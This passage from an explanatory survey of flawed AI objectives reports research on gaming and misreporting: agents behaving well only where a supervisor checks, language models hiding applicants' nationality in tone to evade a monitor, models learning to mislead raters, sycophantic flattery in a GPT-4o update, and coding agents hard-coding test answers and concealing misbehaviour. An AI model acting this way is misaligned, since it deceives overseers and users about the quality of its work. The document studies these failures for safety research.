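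Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment with a flawed reward. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10 percent of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit the flaw. In simulation, the reward is 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

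Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The expected rewards in the last column follow from the environment's rules.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Repaired Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
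| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would have an expected reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies did better by behaving well only where the supervisor looks. Ordinary Sarsa avoided the supervisor by staying in simulation. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa repeatedly incurred the same penalty. Langlois and Everitt consider the last two arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their behavior makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

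An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions ignores damage to itself as well as oversight. Two grid worlds that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017 show this. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can earn a small reward by drinking whisky, after which random moves replace 90 percent of its chosen actions. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

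A designer can sometimes get both right by choosing what to record. If the log records the action the drunk agent chose, rather than the random move that replaced it, Q-learning treats the poor results as a property of the world and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the change to the action depends on what the policy would do in the present state, so it would not work for a supervisor who checks what the policy would do in other states.

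These results do not necessarily apply to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that earned more reward and are commonly used to train language models. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, on a choice between three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1, in an environment that favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa kept choosing the action that earns 1 and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to favour the action that earns −1 and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE instead split its choices between the actions that earn 1 and 0, and averaged −0.54.

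### Retraining on data that the predictions have changed

Supervised learning usually assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the world its training data came from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) studies what happens when they do. In one of its examples, a bank charges more interest to customers it considers risky, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default.

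Their simplest model, a biased coin, can stand for such a bank. Suppose the bank predicts a default probability of 1/2 + θ for one type of customer and 1/2 − θ for another. The actual probabilities are

1/2 + (μ + εθ) and 1/2 − (μ + εθ)

Here μ is how far each type's default rate would be from one half if the predictions had no influence, and ε is the strength of that influence. If μ = 0.1, ε = 0.375, and the bank starts with θ = 0, the riskier customers default 60 percent of the time. Retraining on these outcomes sets θ to 0.1. The new interest rates raise their default rate to 63.75 percent, so the next retraining sets θ to 0.1375. The sequence approaches 0.16, where their predicted and actual default rates are both 66 percent.

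This is a stable point, since retraining on the data that the model produces gives back the same model. In general it lies at μ/(1 − ε). But another value of θ makes the bank's error smaller. If we let the outcomes change with θ, the mean squared error is

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

It is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.4 here. For the riskier customers, the numbers are:

| θ | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Mean squared error |
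|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 0.16 (stable) | 66% | 66% | 0.224 |
| 0.4 (optimal) | 90% | 75% | 0.210 |

At the optimum, the bank exaggerates the risk by 15 points but still has a lower error, because the exaggeration makes the two types of customer more distinct and their behaviour easier to predict. Retraining does not find this strategy, because each round fits θ to the latest data and treats those data as fixed. The learner responds to changes in its customers, including those it caused, but does not account for how a different θ would have changed them.

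This limitation is fortunate for the riskier customers, but retraining still raised their default rate from 60 to 66 percent as a side effect.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth enough and curved enough, and the data do not react too strongly to the model. In the bank example, each round of retraining shrinks the distance to that point to 37.5 percent of what it was. If the data react abruptly, retraining may never converge. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0, and is wrong by 1 every time. A constant prediction of 1/2 would be wrong by only 1/2.

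They also bound the distance between stable points and optima, and the bound shrinks as the predictions' influence weakens. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable points can still be far from optimal. They identify conditions under which the error is a convex function of the model's parameters even after accounting for the model's influence, and give algorithms that minimise it directly. For the bank, such an algorithm would learn to exaggerate. Whether it improves on retraining depends on whether the designer wants accurate predictions by any means, or accurate predictions about customers the bank has not pushed into default.

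### An outer loop that exposes a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. A learner that could gain from such a shift may still not pursue it, because its updates never credit an action with later benefits. The paper calls this incentive hidden, and its experiments show that another part of the training process can reveal it.

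In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its present action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 1/2 but lowers the next one by 1. An agent averages 0 if it always cooperates and −1/2 if it always defects. Krueger and colleagues wanted agents that ignore the future, so they used REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0. As intended, these agents almost always learned to defect.

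They then added population-based training, an outer loop that tunes many agents at once. Every T steps, it replaced the worst-performing fifth of the agents with copies of agents from the best fifth. It ranked them by their reward on the last step of each interval. The reward and the discount factor had not changed, but in large populations with short intervals the agents often learned to cooperate.

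The outer loop favours cooperators because an agent that cooperated on the previous step gets a higher reward on the current one. This happened even when T was 1 and the loop compared agents after every step. An agent that cooperates now has probably been cooperating for a while, so its current reward includes the benefit of its earlier cooperation.

A supervised version gave a similar result. The learner predicts two random quantities that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. A false prediction above 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error, but it stops the other from varying at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent kept the predictions near 0. With the outer loop and a large population, the learners often made the false prediction.

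Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the possible causes. In one, a different outer loop maximised total reward over T steps, and the agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1. In the other, the researchers removed the outer loop and used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0. When they gave the agents an artificial memory of a bad defection and started them in the cooperative state, 10 of 30 cooperated most of the time. Without this preparation, the agents always learned to defect. A cooperating agent that tries defecting earns 1/2, which raises its score for defecting. If it keeps defecting, it earns −1/2 each time and that score falls again, so its scores for cooperating and defecting can stay close for a long time.

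Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The next learner to arrive gets the benefit of any cooperation. In most settings, this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, though with 10 learners and T = 1 the agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Their last experiment simulated a news recommender, much like the one used to test path-specific objectives, with an outer loop that selected among twenty networks for accuracy. Selection made the networks accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among networks with more than 60 percent accuracy. Among less accurate networks, selection was associated with less drift. Context swapping did not help, and Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable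 for this task because the copies of the user population diverge and need different predictions.

The results come from deliberately simple environments and don't show how often the problem arises in practice. But they mean that a designer can't infer a system's incentives from its reward and discount factor alone. A company that trains several recommenders and keeps the one with the best monthly figures is also running an outer loop.

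### Variables that training never separates

Some failures come from the data, and changing the update rule would not fix them. If two variables always move together during training, the data cannot show which of them matters.

Control engineers met this problem in adaptive control, where a controller estimates the plant's parameters while it is controlling the plant. Suppose the plant is

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + b·u_t

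with a = 2 and b = 1, and the controller always sets u_t = −1.5·x_t. The error then halves at each step. The data reveal only the combination a − 1.5b, which is 0.5. The true values fit perfectly, but so do a = 1.25 with b = 0.5, and a = 0.5 with b = 0. According to the last pair, the actuator has no effect and the error disappears by itself. A designer who trusted that estimate would switch the actuator off to save effort, and the error would double at each step.

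Persistence of excitation is the condition that rules this out. Write φ_t for the column (x_t, u_t). The condition requires a window length N and a positive number c such that, in every window of N steps,

Σ φ_t·φ_t′ − c·I is positive semidefinite

Here I is the identity matrix. The condition requires the signals to keep varying by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Under the rule u_t = −1.5·x_t, every φ_t lies on a single line, so the condition fails. Random disturbances to x don't help, because u still follows x exactly. Good control worsens the problem, since both signals shrink as the error approaches zero. An engineer can restore the condition by adding small independent movements to u. Dual control calls this probing, and it makes control somewhat less accurate while it lasts.

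Rewards can leave the same kind of ambiguity. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In test levels where the coin was elsewhere, agents often missed it and carried on to the right-hand end.

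The reward depended on the right variable, the position of the coin, and the coin was on the screen. But during training, going to the end of the level and going to the coin earned exactly the same reward, so no update could favour either policy for its reward. The network and the learning process determined which one the agent learned. An agent that learned to go to the end is competent at dodging enemies but responds little, if at all, to the position of the coin.

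Varying the coin's position in training gives the two policies different rewards. If one level in 50 had a coin that an agent running to the end would miss, that agent would lose 0.2 of a possible 10 on average. In the 2021 experiments, the failure became less likely as more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level also coped with coins anywhere else.

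*CoinRun* (2023) used an algorithm called ACE, which learned from the original training levels and then kept learning on the test levels without reward. The paper reports that the resulting agent generalised to the correct goal, while a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels did not. An agent can learn from unrewarded levels that the coin and the wall are separate, but not which of them the designer cares about, so any method of this kind needs a further assumption to choose between them.

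### Deliberate short-sightedness

The experiments with cooperation and defection used a discount factor of 0 to remove any reason to influence the future. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", adapts this idea to agents that carry out long tasks. It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps.

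Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i to maximise

r_i + γ·r_{i+1} + γ²·r_{i+2} + ...

MONA removes every term after the first and adds an approval term:

r_i + approval_i

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look promising to the overseer. In causal diagram terms, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the present state, reward and approval, but not on later ones.

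Suppose a programmer is trained to write tests and then write code that passes them. Thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 for being correct, but the code earns 0.6 against thorough tests and 1 against trivial ones. With no discounting, ordinary training favours trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 2 rather than 1.6. MONA uses only the first step's reward to train the choice of tests, and that reward is 1 either way, so neither kind of test has an advantage.

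Farquhar and colleagues tested this case with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. One reward scored the model's tests for validity and correctness but not coverage, and a second scored its code by how many of those tests it passed. The model was already good at such problems, so they prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Over ten runs, the model learned under ordinary training to write simple tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

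In their second environment, a model reviews loan applications in two steps. It first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts the right decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality predicts it every time.

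The ordinarily trained model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one rewritten application, it presented a Welsh teacher's income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as a favourable ratio. When the experimenters changed only the nationality to English, the model wrote that the teacher had "very little disposable income". Changing nationalities across the test applications greatly reduced the ordinarily trained model's score, but not that of the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

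The monitor affected this less than one might expect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information. They suspect the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

In the third environment, an agent on a grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push both in and collect the reward twice. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, while agents that optimised over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

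Keeping outcomes out of the approval was essential to preventing the multi-step hack. In the loan task, the hack returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. The trained model learned to signal nationality to the fixed copy through the tone of its summary.

Almost by definition, MONA earns less measured reward than ordinary training, and it can miss good strategies that an overseer would not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to experts at the time but later proved brilliant, and MONA would probably not have learned it. In the loan and programming tasks, the designers did not want the model to earn the reward that MONA gave up, but in a task like Go, where the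 reward is exactly right, giving up reward would mean performing worse. Farquhar and colleagues judged MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the stored answers. An agent might also follow a multi-step strategy it acquired in some other way, since MONA removes only the incentive that comes from its own reinforcement learning. The outer-loop experiments suggest that selecting among trained agents could bring back the incentive that the update rule removed. If developers trained many agents with MONA and kept those with the highest total reward, the selection would favour any agent that happened to write trivial tests.

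## Objectives learned from evaluators who see only part of the outcome

In MONA, an overseer's approval forms part of the objective. Most language models also learn from people's judgements, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers fit this objective to the ratings instead of writing it by hand, so it leaves out what the raters overlook.

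The language model may have all the information it needs, but the people who supply its objective are missing some. This differs from the reactor without a thermometer, where the controller was missing a reading.

### Counting hidden failures as successes

Suppose evaluators watch a software agent at work and count any run without a visible failure as a success. They compare two policies over 100 runs each:

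| | Successes | Visible failures | Hidden failures | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy one | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Policy two | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0.75 |

Policy two fails more often but gets the higher rating, so training on these ratings favours it. If p is the success rate and h is the share of failures that nobody sees, then

rating = p + h(1 − p)

A policy can raise its rating by succeeding more often or by hiding more of its failures. Starting from policy two, 10 more successes per 100 runs would add 0.05 to the rating, and so would hiding another tenth of its failures. Extra successes add less as h grows, and if 90 percent of failures are hidden, the same 10 add only 0.01.

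Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because they converge on 0.60 for policy one and 0.75 for policy two. General scepticism doesn't help either. If the evaluators give every clean-looking run only 80 percent credit, the ratings fall to 0.48 and 0.60, and policy two still scores higher. To get the values right, they would have to know which policy produced each run. A clean-looking run is always a success under policy one but only two times out of three under policy two, and evaluators who allowed for this would arrive at the correct values, 0.60 and 0.50.

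### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general account of this problem. The policy sees the full state of the world, but the rater sees only an observation o of each run. The rater has a belief B(s | o), the probability that the run was really s given what it looked like. If G(s) is the run's true return, meaning its total reward, the rater values the observation at

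V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

The sum covers all possible runs. When comparing two runs, the rater prefers the first with probability

σ(β · (V(o₁) − V(o₂)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and β measures how consistently the rater picks the better-looking run. This is an optimistic assumption, as Lang and colleagues point out, because real raters also make mistakes about things they can see.

Standard RLHF does not account for the rater's limited view. If a given run always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited data learns the apparent return, V(o), up to a constant. The same happens in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

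For any run, the apparent return equals the true return plus any overestimate and minus any underestimate. Averaged over a policy's runs, this becomes

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

The two failure types compare a policy with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has more overestimation than the reference and a higher apparent return.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has less underestimation than the reference but a lower true return.

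Policy two shows deceptive inflation relative to policy one because its overestimation is 0.25 rather than 0. The definition refers only to errors and returns, so a policy can meet it without any intention to deceive.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur when RLHF goes wrong in this setting. A policy that looks best but is not truly optimal has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than a truly optimal policy that does not look best. By the equation above, it must have either more overestimation than the optimal policy, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which makes it a case of overjustification, or both.

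Overjustification is the less familiar failure. In one example, an agent installs a software package, and by default the log shows only errors, so an empty log could mean that the installation worked or that the agent never tried. The agent can also print a long log that proves the installation worked, but the user would rather not see it. Suppose the installation works 80 percent of the time, and a success is worth 1 with the default log and 0.8 with the long one.

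| Policy | True return | Rating if silence means success half the time | Rating if silence means success 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Install with a long log | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Do not install | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The column headings give the rater's belief. A sceptical rater pushes the agent towards the long log, which is overjustification. With a trusting rater, the agent does best by installing nothing, because an agent that never tries never shows an error. Installing nothing meets both definitions, since it also removes the small underestimate that came with quiet installation. Lang and colleagues got the same two outcomes when they trained policies on simulated ratings for this example.

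### When the ratings still determine the true return

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it ignores the rater's limited view, so a designer might model that view explicitly. But even a designer who knows the rater's beliefs exactly can identify the true return function from the ratings only if no other return function would have produced the same ratings.

In the example with two policies, suppose the rater believes that two out of three clean-looking runs are successes. If the true return is 1 for a success and 0 for a hidden failure, the rater values a clean-looking run at 2/3. The value would also be 2/3 if the return were 0.5 for a success and 1 for a hidden failure. The ratings can't distinguish between these two sets of returns, and under the second, the best policy is to fail in ways the rater can't see.

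A second kind of observation can resolve this. Suppose some runs show an early warning, and the rater believes that a clean ending after a warning is a success only one time in three. Let a be the return from a success, b the return from a hidden failure, and w whatever the warning itself adds. The rater values the two kinds of clean-looking run at

without a warning: 2a/3 + b/3

with a warning: w + a/3 + 2b/3

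The designer can find w by comparing visible failures with and without a warning. After subtracting w, the two values differ by (a − b)/3, from which the designer can work out how much better a success is than a hidden failure. The calculation assumes that a warning adds the same amount to every run, which is true if the return is a sum of separate rewards for the states in the run.

Lang and colleagues state the general condition as

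ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The first set, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. The second, im Γ, contains every change that could result from altering the rewards of individual states. If some nonzero change is in both sets, we cannot tell from the ratings whether the true return includes it. Otherwise, the ratings determine the true return up to a constant, which does not affect the choice of policy.

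The researchers tested the idea with simulated raters in four versions of two small software-installation examples. Standard RLHF never found the optimal policy. A variant that was given the raters' beliefs found it in three of the four cases, but in one of those the ratings left some ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

Real raters' beliefs are much harder to obtain, because they differ from person to person and nobody has a belief about every detail of a complex system's state. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided there is no ambiguity. If there is ambiguity, some return functions that fit the ratings perfectly lead to worse policies than ignoring the problem would.

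### Raters with three minutes to decide

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed in an early experiment with human raters that ordinary RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing. The trained models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program and the raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

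Wen and colleagues trained two question-answering models. One used a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments, and the other used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The programming problems had 34 tests each on average, and they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule after seeing that raters usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

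| | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Change in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | +24.1 points |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance, although they earned more for correct judgements.

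In the programming task, the missing variable was how the program behaved on harder inputs. The score used only two tests and didn't measure it, and the raters saw little of it. In the question task, the missing variable was whether the model's argument matched the rest of the passage, which the raters had little time to check. The training judgements came from people other than the raters in the final study, and those who supplied judgements for the task-specific reward had no time limit. The models had therefore learned ways of arguing that also worked on people whose ratings played no part in training.

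### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem soon appeared in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

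Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.4, while users rate them at 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering reply gets the higher overall score only if users' ratings have more than 40 percent of the weight. Two changes that each moved 25 percent of the weight to users' ratings would both pass if tested separately, but together they would make the flattering reply score higher.

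Raters could not see how users fared after the conversation, so the new reward signal did not measure it either. A person who has just read a reply can judge whether it was pleasant, but not yet whether the advice was good. OpenAI conceded in its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time".

OpenAI's pre-release evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy either. It also gave the update to a small number of users and found that they liked it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so, like the reward, it failed to detect the sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called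 wrong.

OpenAI presented its account as an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. The account is good evidence of what the company failed to measure, but weaker evidence that users' ratings caused the problem.

### Passing the tests and writing acceptable code

Automated tests can replace human raters in programming, but they too check only part of the outcome. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the project developers' own tests 38 percent of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

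| Problem found | Passed the tests (4 submissions) | Failed the tests (11 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few new tests | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of quality | 50% | 64% |

Apart from the first row, passing the tests had little connection with the quality of the work, though four submissions are too few to show much. METR estimated that the passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. The original developers took 1.3 hours on a typical task.

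In a larger comparison in March 2026, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches by five models. The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code with tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them.

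After adjusting for that figure, METR found that the models scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests, and that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed. Some rejected patches had poor style, others broke unrelated code, and some did not fix the problem at all.

In both comparisons, the tests did not measure documentation, style or effects on other code. These gaps are not evidence that the models cheated, and in the 2025 comparison the agent could not have tailored its code to the tests because it never saw them. METR suggests that training on automatically checkable rewards may improve models mainly at what the checks measure, but neither comparison tested this. The models had only one attempt, without the feedback a human developer would get, and METR does not claim that they cannot meet maintainers' standards. The newest model in the 2026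 comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

### Current coding agents

An agent that can see the tests can optimise for them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks that ranged from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Each visible test checked one feature, so the visible tests did not measure whether the features worked together. The hidden tests combined the same features, as the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test would use both in one query.

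Every agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, but scores on the hidden ones were lower. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 points for programs of fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs of more than 25,000 lines, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests.

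Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, reasoning that a program meeting the specification would pass both sets of tests. But an agent that honestly tried to combine the features and failed would also produce a gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as we would expect if part of the gap reflects lack of skill.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which the shortcut was optional. Seven agents built statistical models and tried to improve their score on a public test set. In one task, each row of data came from a particular user or device, and the same users and devices appeared in both the training and test data. An agent could look up a user's past results instead of learning the general pattern. This raised the public score, which didn't measure accuracy on new cases, but was useless on a hidden test set with new users.

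Two language models judged the final submissions, and on average they classified 57.1 percent as reward hacking. In half of the runs, the instructions included a rule against such shortcuts:

| Agent's model | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
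| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

Kimi's low rate is misleading, because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. The runs without the rule are weaker evidence than the runs with it, because the agent was told to optimise the public score and validity was not mentioned, so taking the shortcut was arguably following instructions. With the rule, the average was still 54.0 percent.

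Other tests give much lower rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, advises against pooling such figures because they depend on the task, the opportunities for cheating and the rule for what counts as cheating. It finds a comparison between related models more suggestive. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version tuned with reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 percent.

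Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete in 50% of attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

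Some developers now add a second check during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such check, in which another model examined code that had passed the tests, and code that it judged to be a hack earned no reward.

### Does the model represent the missing variable?

A model that does badly on a variable missing from its objective may not represent that variable, or it may represent the variable but not use it because the objective doesn't reward doing so. Ratings and test scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. The difference matters because a model that already represents the variable might need only a better objective, while one that doesn't would first have to learn to represent it.

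The evidence suggests that the agents in *BAITBENCH* noticed the problem and disregarded it. Another language model examined the runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking, and for six of the seven agents it found signs of awareness in at least 88 percent of them. The exception was Kimi K2.5, which showed no sign of awareness in 47 percent of its runs. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. If the agents had failed to notice the problem, this request should have reduced reward hacking, but the rate was 56 percent with or without it.

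However, "awareness" is a broad category here. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78 percent of its hacking runs. It evidently represented the shortcut, but may not have represented that the shortcut would fail on new data.

Wen and colleagues' small models are a harder case, because a model can learn which kinds of argument win approval without representing that a particular answer is wrong. The researchers tested the models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models. This doesn't show that the models lacked the information, since the probe could have been measuring the wrong pattern.

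Both explanations may apply to the same system. In *BAITBENCH*, hacking fell from 71 percent with 100 rows of data to 48 percent with 100,000, though one task did not follow this pattern. More data may have made the honest approach easier. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models trained on test results began to cheat around the time their true performance stopped improving or dropped. When honest progress becomes difficult, a model may therefore turn to a shortcut it could have avoided.

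A cleaner test would change the agent's stated objective without giving it new information about the task. An experimenter could tell the agent that only its score on new users matters, without mentioning that users overlap between the data sets. If the agent changes its method at once, it must already have represented the overlap or been able to work it out. If it keeps the same method, it might not represent the overlap, or it might be disregarding the new instruction. The experimenter would therefore also have to ask it how the method would perform on new users. If the agent answers correctly and then takes the same shortcut, that would be strong evidence that it is disregarding the instruction.

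The rule in *BAITBENCH* only approximated this test. It cut GPT-5.4's rate by 24 points, which shows the model could often avoid the shortcuts. But the rule named the types of shortcut, so it may have supplied information the agent lacked.

METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol both cheated and concealed misbehaviour. The concealment is hard to explain unless the model represents, in some form, what its evaluators would object to. METR was still somewhat reassured that the misconduct was easy to see, and would worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The two policies at the start of this section pose the same problem, because policy two failed more often than policy one but had only 25 visible failures to policy one's 40.

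## Ways to bring omitted variables back

A designer who suspects that an objective omits a variable can repair it in several ways, depending on what they know. If they can name and measure the variable, adding a constraint on it may be enough. A penalty on side effects doesn't require them to name the variable, but it needs a standard for what counts as a change. Other methods treat the stated objective as evidence about the true one, or have people revise the stated objective while the system runs.

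### Holding a variable fixed

In Neth's two-feature example, true utility is x + y, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. Maximising the proxy x from a start at (3, 3) lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25. If the optimiser must also keep y at 3 or more, x can rise only to 3.58, and true utility is 6.58. The highest feasible true utility is 6.64.

The floor on y doesn't have to be exact:

| Floor on y | x | Total |
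|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |

Any floor between 2 and 4 leaves people at least as well off as they were at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. The designer's proxy is the true utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values. As long as the optimiser doesn't change those attributes, the proxy equals true utility, so any increase in the proxy raises true utility by the same amount.

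How much people gain depends on the starting state. From (3, 0.5), holding y at 0.5 lets x rise to 4.22, for a total of only 4.72. Freezing a variable can also prevent improvements. In the earlier factory example, the workers start with no rest, and two hours of rest would raise output from 6 to 10. An optimiser that must keep rest at exactly zero cannot make this change, but one with a floor of zero can. The difference between freezing a variable and setting a floor doesn't matter in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because raising an omitted attribute always uses up resources there, so the optimiser never gains by raising one.

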